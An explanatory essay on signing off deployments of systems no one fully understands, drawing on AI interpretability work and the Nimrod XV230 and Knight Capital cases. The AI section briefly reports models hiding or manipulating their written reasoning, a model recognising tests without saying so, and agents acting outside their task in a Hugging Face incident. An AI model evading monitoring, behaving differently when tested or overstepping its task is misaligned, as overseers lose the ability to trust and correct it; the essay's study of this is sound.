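# Who can responsibly sign off on deploying a system nobody fully understands

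## What signing off means when no one understands the whole system

Before an organisation puts a complex system into use, a person or body with the authority to approve it, called the signatory, has to sign off. Signing off means recording a decision that the system may go into use and accepting the risk that remains. The signatory can approve the deployment, refuse it, delay it, or approve it with conditions. Engineers call this choice the go/no-go decision. Aircraft operators, banks and AI companies all work in roughly this way.

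The person who signs off on a system has personally examined almost none of it. A bank director who approves a move to new software has not read the software. The head of an AI company who approves a new model has seen summaries of tests that other people designed, ran and interpreted. Automation moves the signatory further from the work. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) now handle much of the troubleshooting that its researchers used to bring to colleagues. In a post that Fortune (2026) quoted, the company added that people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". They base those decisions on a growing amount of work that they did not do and mostly could not check.

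### Scattered knowledge and missing knowledge

A system can exceed one person's understanding in two quite different ways.

A bank's software includes a ledger of accounts, a payments system, a fraud filter, a mobile app and the machines they run on. An engineer maintains each part and can explain, line by line if necessary, why it behaves as it does. No one can do this for every part, and trouble tends to start where the parts interact. Suppose the fraud filter needs an answer from the ledger within half a second, the new ledger takes two seconds at the end of the month, and neither team knows the other's figure. Between them, the teams know enough to prevent the failure, but no one knows which two engineers need to talk.

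With a neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI models, there may be no expert who can fully explain how the system works. Engineers choose the network's general layout and its training data, but a computer sets the billions of numbers that determine its output, adjusting them a little at a time until the output scores well. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes AI as "grown more than designed". Researchers can find small mechanisms inside a network, much as neuroscientists do in a brain, but they have no description of its overall behaviour that they fully understand. Large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them, and those results become harder to interpret as the models improve. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has also acknowledged that when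 a model summarises a financial document, its makers cannot say precisely why it chose one word over another or why it made a mistake.

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a trained network. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to break a network into components and fully describe how they interact to produce its behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) reports that over the past year the team has shifted substantially towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. In December 2025, Lewis Smith and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar shift, from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems. Anyone signing off a model in the near future should therefore not expect to have a complete explanation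 of it.

Part of the urgency is that an easier substitute, monitoring a model's written reasoning, is becoming less reliable. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and people or other programs can read this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. OpenAI made such monitoring its main bet, and tried to avoid rewarding or punishing the written reasoning in training so that models would have no direct incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki now says the company can rely on the method less and less, because reasoning is increasingly mixed with messages to people and other AIs, which the company does have to supervise, and because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. Lindsey shares this concern, noting that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without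 written reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Tools that give a partial understanding of a model already inform release decisions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic used in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. One copy of the model learns to turn a snapshot of internal activity into text, and a second copy learns to rebuild the snapshot from that text alone. If the rebuilt snapshot is close to the original, the text must have carried much of its information. The tool revealed cases where Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. This matters to a signatory because good behaviour in a test the model recognises is weaker evidence of how it will behave outside one. The training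 doesn't directly reward faithful explanations, so the researchers checked their findings by independent methods. A signatory who hears of such a finding is still depending on researchers who used one trained model's description of another.

Nick Cammarata offers a more hopeful picture in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together in a tangle. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, whose preliminary audits of an open model, Qwen3-32B, suggest that roughly 90% of the units examined have one main job and about 7% have two related ones, with only 2–4% not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, but calls the overall claim a working hypothesis. In a 2026 forum post, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters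 praises the work but points out that nobody outside the leading labs can tell whether the techniques apply to models whose designs are secret. If the hypothesis is right, researchers could say what nearly every unit does, which would be real progress. But the signatory would still face the bank's problem, because the knowledge would be scattered and nobody could hold all of it in mind or foresee what the units will do together in a new situation.

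### What a signature does

Signing off authorizes engineers to start a system they already had the means to start. The signatory also accepts the residual risk, which is the risk that always remains once all safeguards are in place. And everyone knows in advance who will have to answer if things go wrong.

An honest signature means that the signatory has received an account of the system from particular people, has grounds for relying on them, and accepts the questions their account leaves unanswered. It does not imply that the signatory understood the system, though outsiders often read it that way.

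It helps to distinguish four roles in the release of an AI model: doing the work, advising, deciding and being accountable. A red team, for example, does the work of trying to find out how the system fails or how someone could misuse it. An advisory body reads the results and recommends a decision, which it can neither make nor block. Someone else makes the decision. The accountable person or body must explain it afterwards and bear the consequences if it was a bad one. The same person usually decides and is accountable, but the roles can separate, as when a board must answer for its chief executive's choice. People's actual roles can also differ from their formal ones. If a chief executive has never gone against an advisory committee, the committee is in effect deciding, and its members may not know it. When enough people contribute, it becomes hard to find anyone who deserves the blame,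 which political theorists call the problem of many hands.

### The safety case

In several industries, the signatory receives a safety case, a standard form of structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. For example, a hospital might want a small robot cart to carry laundry along a basement corridor, and its facilities director would have to approve it.

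The *claim* is that the cart will not seriously injure anyone. The *argument* is that a sensor stops the cart before it reaches a person, and that if the sensor fails, the cart is too slow and light to do worse than bruise a leg. The *evidence* is 2,000 trials in which the cart stopped for a dummy every time, plus measurements of the bumper's force against an adult shin. The *conditions of use* are a corridor open only to staff, a dry floor, a top speed of 3 km/h and a load of at most 60 kg.

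Laid out like this, the case lets the director see what depends on what without knowing anything about sensors. If the two thousand trials without a failure were independent and resembled real encounters, they show with 95% confidence only that the sensor fails less than about once in 670 encounters (the failure rate *p* at which (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰⁰ falls to 5%). A cart that meets people forty times a day could fail to stop about twenty times a year without contradicting the trials. The claim therefore depends heavily on the bumper measurements, and the director should ask most of the available questions about them. The conditions matter just as much. If the hospital later sends the cart to a ward where toddlers visit, the evidence will all still be true, but a toddler's head is at bumper height and nobody has measured an impact there.

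The practice developed in Britain's nuclear industry after the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor. It spread to offshore oil after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended that operators be required to demonstrate to a regulator that their installations were safe. Previously, they had mostly followed detailed rules. Railways, the armed forces and other industries use versions of the practice.

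Pachocki wants AI companies to build up safety cases step by step for more capable models, but missing knowledge makes the argument in such a case hard to supply. The argument about the cart relies on a known mechanism. The bumper cannot hit hard because the cart is slow and light, and this holds even in encounters that nobody tried. For a neural network, the argument has to go from behaviour in tests to behaviour in use, and little is known about the mechanism that connects them. Pachocki concedes that the field has no satisfactory theory of when that step is sound, and he gives an example where it failed because evidence about one boundary did not carry over to similar ones. In an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's agents respected a boundary against manipulating people, yet took other actions outside their task that went against the spirit of values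 they had learned in other settings.

### When it is rational to rely on people one cannot check

The philosopher John Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, gives the best-known reply to the view that nobody should sign what they cannot verify. Suppose A has evidence for a claim and B has none, but B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe it. Hardwig thinks B can rationally believe the claim, even if B has not done the inquiry, could never learn to do it, cannot judge the quality of A's evidence and might not understand it. In any complex culture, people jointly know far more than one person can check. If beliefs like B's were irrational, people would become less rational as their culture learned more, which seems absurd. Someone who insisted on thinking for themselves about every subject would end up with crude and untested beliefs.

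However, B's reasons concern A and add nothing to the case for *p*, so the chain of trust has to end in somebody who has the evidence. B can ask a third expert, C, whether A is any good, but this only lengthens the chain.

Hardwig's example of a long chain is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 working years combined collecting the data, and many of the 99 would not have known how a given number in the paper was produced. He reduces the pattern to five people, and his version fits the laundry cart well. A has tested the sensor. C trusts A's result and infers that the cart will rarely touch anyone. B has measured the bumper. D trusts both B and C, and concludes from their findings that the cart will not seriously injure people. E, the director, knows only that D knows this. Hardwig says that either E can know something without having the evidence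 for it, or only the group knows it. He leaves the choice to the reader. The second option is awkward for sign-off because one person may be signing for something that only the group knows.

The chain is also less reliable than each judgment in it. If each of five people is independently right 95% of the time, all five are right only about 77% of the time. How best to combine such partial judgments is a separate problem.

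To rely on A reasonably, B needs grounds for thinking that A has carried out the inquiry. Hardwig also says a layman may refuse to defer if the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying, will not admit a mistake, is covering for colleagues, or is giving in to pressure from them. Such suspicions matter more for a layman than among fellow experts, who can test an argument on its merits and detect the bias. If the experts disagree and B cannot rank them, B should suspend belief or admit to choosing on some other basis.

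Hardwig treats these circumstances as exceptions, though often important ones, but they are close to normal inside a company with a launch date. The people who know a product best usually built it and want it released, as do their colleagues. The person signing off therefore has reason to seek a judgment from someone with less at stake, and to find out whether anyone disagreed before the summary reached the top. Delay is the practical equivalent of suspending belief, though it can have drawbacks of its own. Pachocki holds that the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI.

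A deeper limit is that the necessary knowledge may be missing. Hardwig confines his argument to propositions for which there is evidence, and requires the chain to end with someone who has it. For a bank's software, that person normally exists. But perhaps no one has sufficient evidence that a new model will behave well among millions of users, however able and honest its testers are. A signatory can still rationally trust the testers about what they tested and saw. But the testers may be laymen too when judging whether those results show that the model is safe in use, even if they sound confident.

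An outsider judging a sign-off can start by asking who knew what. If nobody knew the fact that later mattered, the fault may lie in the testing, or in approving something that no available test could settle. If somebody did know, the outsider can ask what reached the signatory, which depends on the reporting line, the route by which a finding or objection travels from the person who has it to the person who decides. The outsider can also check whether the signatory claimed that the system was safe, stated that a process was complete, or accepted particular risks under particular conditions. The last question is what happened afterwards to the system and to the people who signed.

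## Nimrod XV230: how a flawed safety case was approved

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF), was on a mission over Helmand Province in Afghanistan and had just refuelled in the air. The crew received two warnings at almost the same time, one of fire in the bomb bay and one of smoke. Within a minute the cabin lost pressure. The pilots turned for Kandahar, but six minutes after the first warning a Harrier pilot saw the aircraft explode at about 3,000 feet. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the later inquiry, said in a 2013 speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, that the crew never had a chance of controlling the fire. The fire was in a part of the lower fuselage that they could not reach and that had no automatic fire extinguishing system.

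The RAF's Board of Inquiry concluded that fuel had escaped into a compartment on the aircraft's right side and ignited on a hot duct. Enemy action was not involved. The manufacturer, Hawker Siddeley, had fitted a hot-air duct there in about 1969. British Aerospace, later BAE Systems, extended the hot ductwork in about 1979 to serve a cooling pack and added permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. Haddon-Cave thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, with a leaking coupling as the next most likely source.

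The government published his report, *The Nimrod Review*, on 28 October 2009. The report criticised ten people by name. Hugh Pennington notes in *Normalisation of Deviance* that the inquiry had no statutory powers, sat in Ministry of Defence premises and borrowed some of the ministry's staff, but that its naming of the incompetent leaves no doubt about its independence. The report also concluded, with unusual firmness, that if the ministry and its contractors had used proper skill and care when they drew up the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005, they would have found and dealt with the fire risk, and XV230 would not have been lost.

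### Three organisations and Hazard H73

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft type. The Nimrod had entered service in 1969, so its safety case covered a design more than thirty years old. The ministry's Nimrod Integrated Project Team, which managed support for the fleet, commissioned BAE Systems to carry out the first two phases and did the third itself. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The review's executive summary, which a training company reprints as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes what each of them did.

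BAE's job was to identify what could destroy the aircraft, assess how bad and how likely each hazard was, and record what kept it under control. It identified the hazard that mattered, H73, a catastrophic fire involving the hot duct, but never properly assessed it and left it marked "Open" and "Unclassified". BAE left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, with some, like H73, in both groups. Many had only a vague recommendation that somebody do further work. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the other two organisations the impression that it had finished the task and that they could sign it off. Haddon-Cave found that BAE deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open or unclassified.

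The project team was supposed to be what the review calls an "intelligent customer", one that knows enough to judge what it is buying. But its managers handed the project to a relatively junior person and supervised that person too little. The team signed without reading BAE's reports carefully or checking the work in any other way. In the third phase, it had to decide what to do about the hazards BAE had left. It classified H73 as "Tolerable", which in Haddon-Cave's view it plainly was not. The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* reports the review's explanation that the team's safety manager assessed hazards himself in a slapdash way and, when he realised he had overlooked important matters, covered up his mistakes and did not tell his superiors. The review also said he should not have been put in that position with so little guidance.

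QinetiQ should have checked that BAE had classified the risks appropriately and had included evidence that safeguards worked. Instead, it sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical handover meeting, where he asked no intelligent questions, and it later signed off BAE's reports without reading any of them. This happened partly because QinetiQ never clarified its role and the project team never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case.

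Each organisation had some excuse for believing, as Hardwig requires, that another had carried out the inquiry. The project team had the manufacturer BAE's reports and an outside adviser, QinetiQ, had approved them. But QinetiQ had not read the reports, so its signature added no information to BAE's. The signature may have done harm, because an apparent second check makes a third look unnecessary.

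BAE's own reports recorded the unfinished hazards, and its managers knew about them. A signatory who didn't understand ducts or fuel couplings could still have asked how many hazards were open and which of them could destroy the aircraft. Instead, the handover and sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon, according to Haddon-Cave's later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017).

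The air crew and engineers at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's home base, were best placed to object to the safety case, but none of them had any part in drawing it up, and very few knew that it existed. In November 2004, before the safety case was complete, the hot duct in another Nimrod, XV227, ruptured. Haddon-Cave says this should have been a wake-up call.

### Safe because it had always flown

According to Haddon-Cave, so many people treated the work lightly because almost everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after thirty years of successful flying. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes a safety case as a way for organisations to demonstrate safety to themselves first, but the people working on the Nimrod did not feel they needed convincing. People who are already sure an aircraft is safe treat an open hazard as a blank to fill in on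 a form, so they used the safety case to record their belief rather than to test it.

The belief had some basis, because thirty years of flying is evidence, and often better evidence than a consultant's diagram. But the aircraft and the way the RAF used it had changed over that time. The permanent refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989, so at most half of the record was relevant to the most likely cause of the fire. The RAF began to use the fleet much more heavily in the late 1990s, over Kosovo and then Afghanistan and Iraq. Meanwhile the aircraft were ageing, and the ministry kept postponing their retirement because the replacement was late.

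Nimrods had also leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s without disaster, and people had come to treat these warnings as normal. Safety researchers call this "normalisation of deviance", where each harmless departure from the design makes the next seem more acceptable. The review found that management had neither monitored trends in leaks nor analysed past duct failures. Without that work, nobody could tell whether thirty years without a fatal fire of this kind was due to sound design or luck.

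Budget cuts and reorganisation made it harder to pause and ask questions. The review's thirteenth chapter, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, describes a ministry ordered to cut its logistics costs by 20% in five years while it fought two wars. In July 1998 an airworthiness team warned that the Nimrod force was doing the same amount of work with far fewer people. The warning was dismissed in the notes of a meeting that September as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Over the next few years the ministry abolished the post of Chief Engineer RAF, let full airworthiness audits lapse, and removed a tier of senior officers from the chain through which it delegated responsibility for airworthiness. A former senior officer told the inquiry that by 2004 anyone who wanted to get ahead had to be on top of the budget, whereas previously they had to be on top of airworthiness.

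Lord Cullen had heard many of the same complaints about railway safety cases during his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash. Witnesses told him that outside consultants wrote the cases, that operators produced them mainly to satisfy the regulations, and that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the case was any good. His reports began to appear in 2001, the year work on the Nimrod safety case started.

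### What the people criticised said

The Ministry of Defence's *MOD responds to publication of Nimrod review* (2009) records that the Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, apologised again to the families on the day of publication for the mistakes that had been made. The companies were more guarded at first. In statements collected in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*, BAE said that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", while QinetiQ wanted time to digest the report and promised to learn from it. BAE had a point about the fuel, since most of the wreckage disappeared and the review only ranks the possible sources by likelihood. But Haddon-Cave had no doubt about what ignited the fuel, and H73 needed closing wherever the fuel came from. In *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*,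 published by the same centre, one of the two contractors also apologised unreservedly for failings in how it had applied its own procedures.

Group Captain George Baber led the project team and had signed for its work. He told the inquiry that his superiors sometimes gave him too little supervision, and that he felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed the tier of officers above him. At the inquest in 2008, according to a BBC report reposted in the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, he said that the Nimrod would not have passed as safe to fly if the team had known earlier what it knew by the time of the inquest. That is hard to reconcile with the review, since H73 was already on the list. Haddon-Cave accepted that the cuts and reorganisation partly explained Baber's failures, but did not excuse them.

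BAE's chief airworthiness engineer, Chris Lowe, claimed to have kept only a "top level" eye on the project, but the review found that he had been very much hands-on. Air Chief Marshal Sir Malcolm Pledger, who ran defence logistics from September 2002, admitted to the inquiry that he had not felt fully qualified for the post. The review criticised him for pressing on with the savings target without asking whether it was still sensible.

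### A named person who can stop the flying

Haddon-Cave said in 2013 that the ministry had more committees and working parties on safety than the United Nations, and that it was hard to work out who was responsible for what. His two main remedies were an independent regulator and a duty holder. The ministry set up the regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, in April 2010. The duty holder is a named person in the command that operates the aircraft, with the authority and money to stop operations.

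*Guidance on the Conduct of Aircraft Zonal Hazard Analysis (ZHA)* (Jones and Wilson, 2016) explains that the authority's rules require duty holders to identify and assess the risks to life on the aircraft they are responsible for, and to demonstrate that each risk is tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable". A risk meets the second test if reducing it further would not be worth the cost and trouble, even if the risk is not zero. This test is easy to misunderstand. Haddon-Cave thought the coroner at the inquest had misunderstood it when he recommended grounding the Nimrod fleet until certain repairs were complete.

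Baber's team sat in the logistics organisation, whose chief goal was to save money. The people who would be on board if the team was wrong did not know what it had signed. A duty holder, by contrast, commands those people. The duty holder needs money as much as authority, because without money to fix a known fault, the only choice is to fly with it or not fly. A duty holder also has missions to carry out and could be tempted to tolerate too much risk, which is a reason to have a regulator outside the chain of command.

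The review also recommended bringing safety cases in-house and renaming them "Risk Cases", because their purpose was to manage risk, not to assume safety. They were to be short and easy to understand, with front-line crews and maintainers playing a major part in writing them. The authority's manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, still uses the term "safety case", but it makes the operator, who understands the system, responsible for identifying and managing the risks.

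The evidence on how well this has worked is thin and mixed. In 2013 Haddon-Cave said the new authority was well on the way to becoming a world-class organisation, but he was judging his own remedy after only three years. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, a consultancy's running account, reports that the RAF grounded all six of its Sentry radar aircraft in November 2016 after a routine inspection found serious problems with wiring and cabin equipment. According to press reports, wires under the floor had been arcing and fire blankets were not fireproof.

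Somebody grounded a fleet because of a fire risk before anyone died, which nobody had done for the Nimrod. Yet the faults had persisted through six years of the new regime before an inspection found them. At an engineering seminar in October 2017, speakers discussed poor standards of wiring maintenance and the use of safety reports to intimidate management. Aerossurance cited this in questioning how much had changed since 2006, though it credited newly appointed staff with positive action. Its 2023 article on the loss of an RAF F-35B fighter was headed "An Organisational Accident", a description that would also have suited the loss of XV230.

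### Whether safety cases make anything safer

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thinks the safety case method itself is the problem. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, she observes that certification schemes differ greatly in the evidence they require and how they reach a decision. Her best-known objection to safety cases is that they invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) compares her criticisms with Haddon-Cave's and finds them similar.

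Confirmation bias can enter a safety case twice. Whoever writes the case starts from the conclusion that the system is safe and looks for support. The reviewer then checks whether each step of the finished argument holds, which is a different task from looking for dangers the argument leaves out. In a 2014 mailing-list exchange, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Andrew Rae summarised Leveson as saying that regulators come to share the mindset of those presenting the evidence when they should be acting as adversaries. Chris Hobbs writes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015) that research shows it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of the bias.

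Peter Ladkin replied to Rae by asking why, if the bias is such a problem, it does not plague the engineers who approve designs in civil aviation, where certification works differently. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, from the same list, describes companies that presented the same case for the same equipment under both systems, and reports no sign of a systematic difference in how people assessed it. These are experienced people's impressions, and they count against the idea that safety cases are uniquely bad. They are weaker evidence that assessors are unbiased, because a comparison would show no difference if assessors under both systems were equally biased.

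Habli, Alexander and Hawkins offer a more careful defence. They reject some objections as resting on false premises, for example that developers only ever write a safety case once the system is finished, though this did happen with the Nimrod, three decades after the aircraft was finished. They accept that confirmation bias is a credible worry, but point out that one could ask whether any safety activity works and is worth the cost, and that nobody has answered this for most of them. So there is no good evidence that safety cases reduce accidents, or that the alternatives do better. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) adds that researchers knew little even about what safety experts thought of the method's benefits and difficulties.

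Haddon-Cave recommended that the ministry keep the concept of safety cases, although their critics often cite the Nimrod. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* says the accident report named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the loss. Haddon-Cave did write that they had created a culture of "paper safety", and later called some of them positively dangerous, but in 2017 he described them as invaluable when people use them properly.

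The details support his reading. Confirmation bias helps to explain why the project team could look at a possible fire beside a fuel leak and call it tolerable, but not why nobody at QinetiQ opened the reports, or why BAE kept quiet about the unfinished work. The fatal hazard was already on the list the method produced, and almost any method would have failed if the people using it did not read the results. Tim Kelly, a safety-case specialist at the University of York whose work Haddon-Cave recommends, says a safety case needs one person who can build the argument and another who can attack it, and that the second is too often missing. Training could help to close that gap.

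## Knight Capital: a chief executive's certificate built on eight others

Knight Capital was a brokerage in Jersey City that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. When the New York market opened on 1 August 2012, its software began trading shares that no customer had asked for, and the firm took about 45 minutes to stop it. By then Knight had mistakenly bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these trades. Its own shares fell by three-quarters in two days, according to KSL's *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch*. Within a year it had merged with a rival, Getco.

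Less than five months before the accident, Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate about the controls on its trading, relying on signed statements from eight senior employees. The fullest public account of the accident and the certificate is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an enforcement order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets. The SEC reports no concealment like that in the Nimrod case, where people signed reports they had not read and kept quiet about work they had not finished. It accepts that all nine signatories believed the firm was complying with the law.

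### Old code on the eighth server

The program that failed was an order router called SMARS, which ran on eight servers. It received customers' orders, known as parent orders, and split them into smaller child orders that it sent to exchanges. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, the router might send ten orders for 100 shares each. It had to stop sending orders once the customer had all 1,000.

SMARS contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. While it was in use, a counter added up the shares bought for each parent order and stopped Power Peg once the order was filled. In 2005 Knight's engineers moved the counter to an earlier point in the router so that another application could use it. They did not retest Power Peg, which could no longer stop once it started sending orders. This did no harm for seven years because nothing called Power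 Peg.

In July 2012 the SEC approved a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Knight wrote new router code for the programme, meant to replace the old Power Peg code, and reused the flag (a yes/no setting on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Setting the flag to "yes" would send an order to the new programme on a server with the new code, but would start Power Peg on a server with the old code. The change was therefore safe only if all eight servers received the new code.

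Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked. Other groups at Knight had written procedures for installing code, but the group responsible for SMARS had none.

On the morning of 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth received 212 parent orders carrying the flag and kept sending child orders for them. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the router. The child orders led to over 4 million executions, about 19,000 for each customer order, involving 397 million shares in 154 stocks. In 37 of those stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors also traded at the wrong price.

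J. R. Varma, a finance professor, considers the missed server perhaps the least serious mistake. In *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, he argues that the worst was failing to retest Power Peg in 2005, since firms should test even unused code if they leave it in place. But the engineers who moved the counter could not have known that someone would reuse the flag seven years later, and the SEC does not say whether anyone working on the 2012 change knew that the counter had moved.

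### What people could see that morning

At about 8:01 a.m., an internal system at Knight began sending a group of employees automated emails about the fault. The emails named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled", and 97 arrived before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The name "Power Peg" would probably have meant little to anyone who had joined since 2003.

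When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in the 33 Account, where Knight temporarily held trades that its systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but the monitoring screen did not display limits, so staff had to remember them. The screen also raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the positions were coming from. Officials on the exchange floor also noticed the odd trades and warned Knight that it was the source, according to the business school magazine INSEAD Knowledge.

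Meanwhile the engineers were trying to diagnose the problem while the market was open. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which would have been sensible if that code had been at fault. The removal left Power Peg on all eight servers, and flagged orders now triggered it on every one.

If somebody had connected the emails with the trades, the engineers would have known what to look for. But they could have stopped the losses without a diagnosis by disconnecting the router from the market. The SEC found that Knight had given its technology staff no clear guidance about when to do that. Disconnecting a router that handles more than 1% of US share trading is expensive if the alarm is false, and an engineer without instructions may well prefer to keep looking for the bug.

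### What the reviews looked for

The law already required Knight to have controls against this kind of accident. In November 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, for brokers with direct access to exchanges. *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires controls that reject orders that would take the firm past a preset capital limit, as well as orders that appear to be mistakes or duplicates. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must then certify that they comply with the rule and that the review took place. The rule is still in force, and the brokerage industry's self-regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), devotes a section to it in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

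The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) required the chief executive or an equivalent officer to sign the certificate, although some firms had asked whether a chief risk officer, a chief compliance officer or an outside firm could sign instead. The SEC thought the most senior manager should carry this responsibility, and that the requirement would get business and compliance staff to talk to each other.

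Knight's chief executive signed the certificate in March 2012, before the exchange's new programme had approval. The SEC mentions nobody who approved the router code itself for release, so the certificate is the closest thing to a sign-off in the case. It concerned the controls that should have limited the damage from any faulty release.

Before signing, the chief executive received a report on the firm's reviews, with sub-certifications from eight senior employees. A sub-certification is a subordinate's signed statement about one part of a system, which a more senior signer relies on. The reviews had started in 2011, when the compliance department and staff from the business and technology units compiled an inventory of Knight's controls and confirmed that the controls worked as intended. The reviewers concluded that the firm satisfied the rule.

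An inventory of existing controls does not show which ones are missing. Knight had controls at several points before orders reached SMARS, its order router, and the inventory could confirm those. It had no adequate control at the last point before orders reached the market, such as a comparison of the orders entering and leaving the router. The reviewers did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

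Later reviews followed written procedures, but staff disagreed about whether some of these required them to evaluate the controls or only to confirm that they existed. One procedure, meant to test whether the controls were reasonable, left out those on the firm's total capital and on duplicate orders, either of which might have reduced the losses on 1 August. Reviewers also spent much of their time correcting the firm's written description of its systems, which at first omitted a trading group responsible for a large share of its orders. The chief executive knew when he signed the certificate that revisions were still under way.

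Knight also had an earlier warning. In October 2011, after a weekend disaster-recovery test, one of its trading desks kept using the test data to quote prices on the Monday, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed how that system worked and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. Daniel Hawke, who led the SEC's market abuse unit, said that brokers should ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned and what would limit the harm. Doing this for every component would have covered the router. Pfeifer (2013), in *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine*, quotes Hawke as blaming the catastrophe on Knight's failure to ask these questions.

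How much the eight signatures added depends on how independent they were, and all eight were attached to one report about one set of reviews. On Hardwig's account of relying on experts, the chief executive needed good reason to think that someone below him had the evidence. He probably had such a reason, but no one had examined what would happen if the router failed, so there was no evidence on that point to pass up to him.

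### Certifying processes and certifying results

The certificate was also worded incorrectly. It stated that Knight had "processes" in place to comply with the rule, but the rule required it to state that Knight's controls and procedures did comply. The eight employees' report contained a similar error. The SEC accepted that the mistake was unintentional, that the chief executive had not noticed it, and that he thought he was certifying compliance, but it still treated the certificate as a violation.

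A firm can truthfully state that it has a process for reviewing its controls even if the reviews are poor and the controls do not work. A statement that the controls themselves comply, however, can be false if a control is bad. Controls that comply can still fail, because the rule only requires them to be "reasonably designed".

Knight may have taken the word from another form. Under FINRA's *3130. Annual Certification of Compliance and Supervisory Processes*, chief executives of brokerages must also certify each year that the firm "has in place processes" for maintaining and testing its compliance policies. Under FINRA's notes to the rule, the signatory certifies nothing more than this, and the report behind the certificate need not contain any conclusions. The SEC's order does not discuss where Knight's wording came from. But when the SEC was drafting the market access rule, several firms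 asked whether the FINRA certificate could satisfy it. The SEC answered that the two certifications were separate, though a firm could combine them in one document if it included the substance of each.

Correcting the wording would have put the certificate in the required form but made it false, because the SEC found that the controls did not comply. The defective version was arguably closer to the truth. A stronger statement is useful if the person signing it first checks the basis for it, as the SEC hoped when it insisted that the chief executive sign. But all nine signatories at Knight believed they were making the stronger statement, and none of them seems to have asked about the router.

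### A fine for the firm

Knight settled the case on 16 October 2013 without admitting or denying the findings. It paid $12 million, less than 3% of what it had lost in the accident. The case was the first the SEC had brought under the market access rule.

Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review its software development and trading controls. The consultant, rather than anyone at Knight, had to certify in writing that the controls were reasonably designed. Knight could not dismiss the consultant without the approval of SEC staff, and the consultant could not take other work from Knight for two years afterwards. Within 180 days of certifying, the consultant had to complete a further review of whether Knight was following its new procedures.

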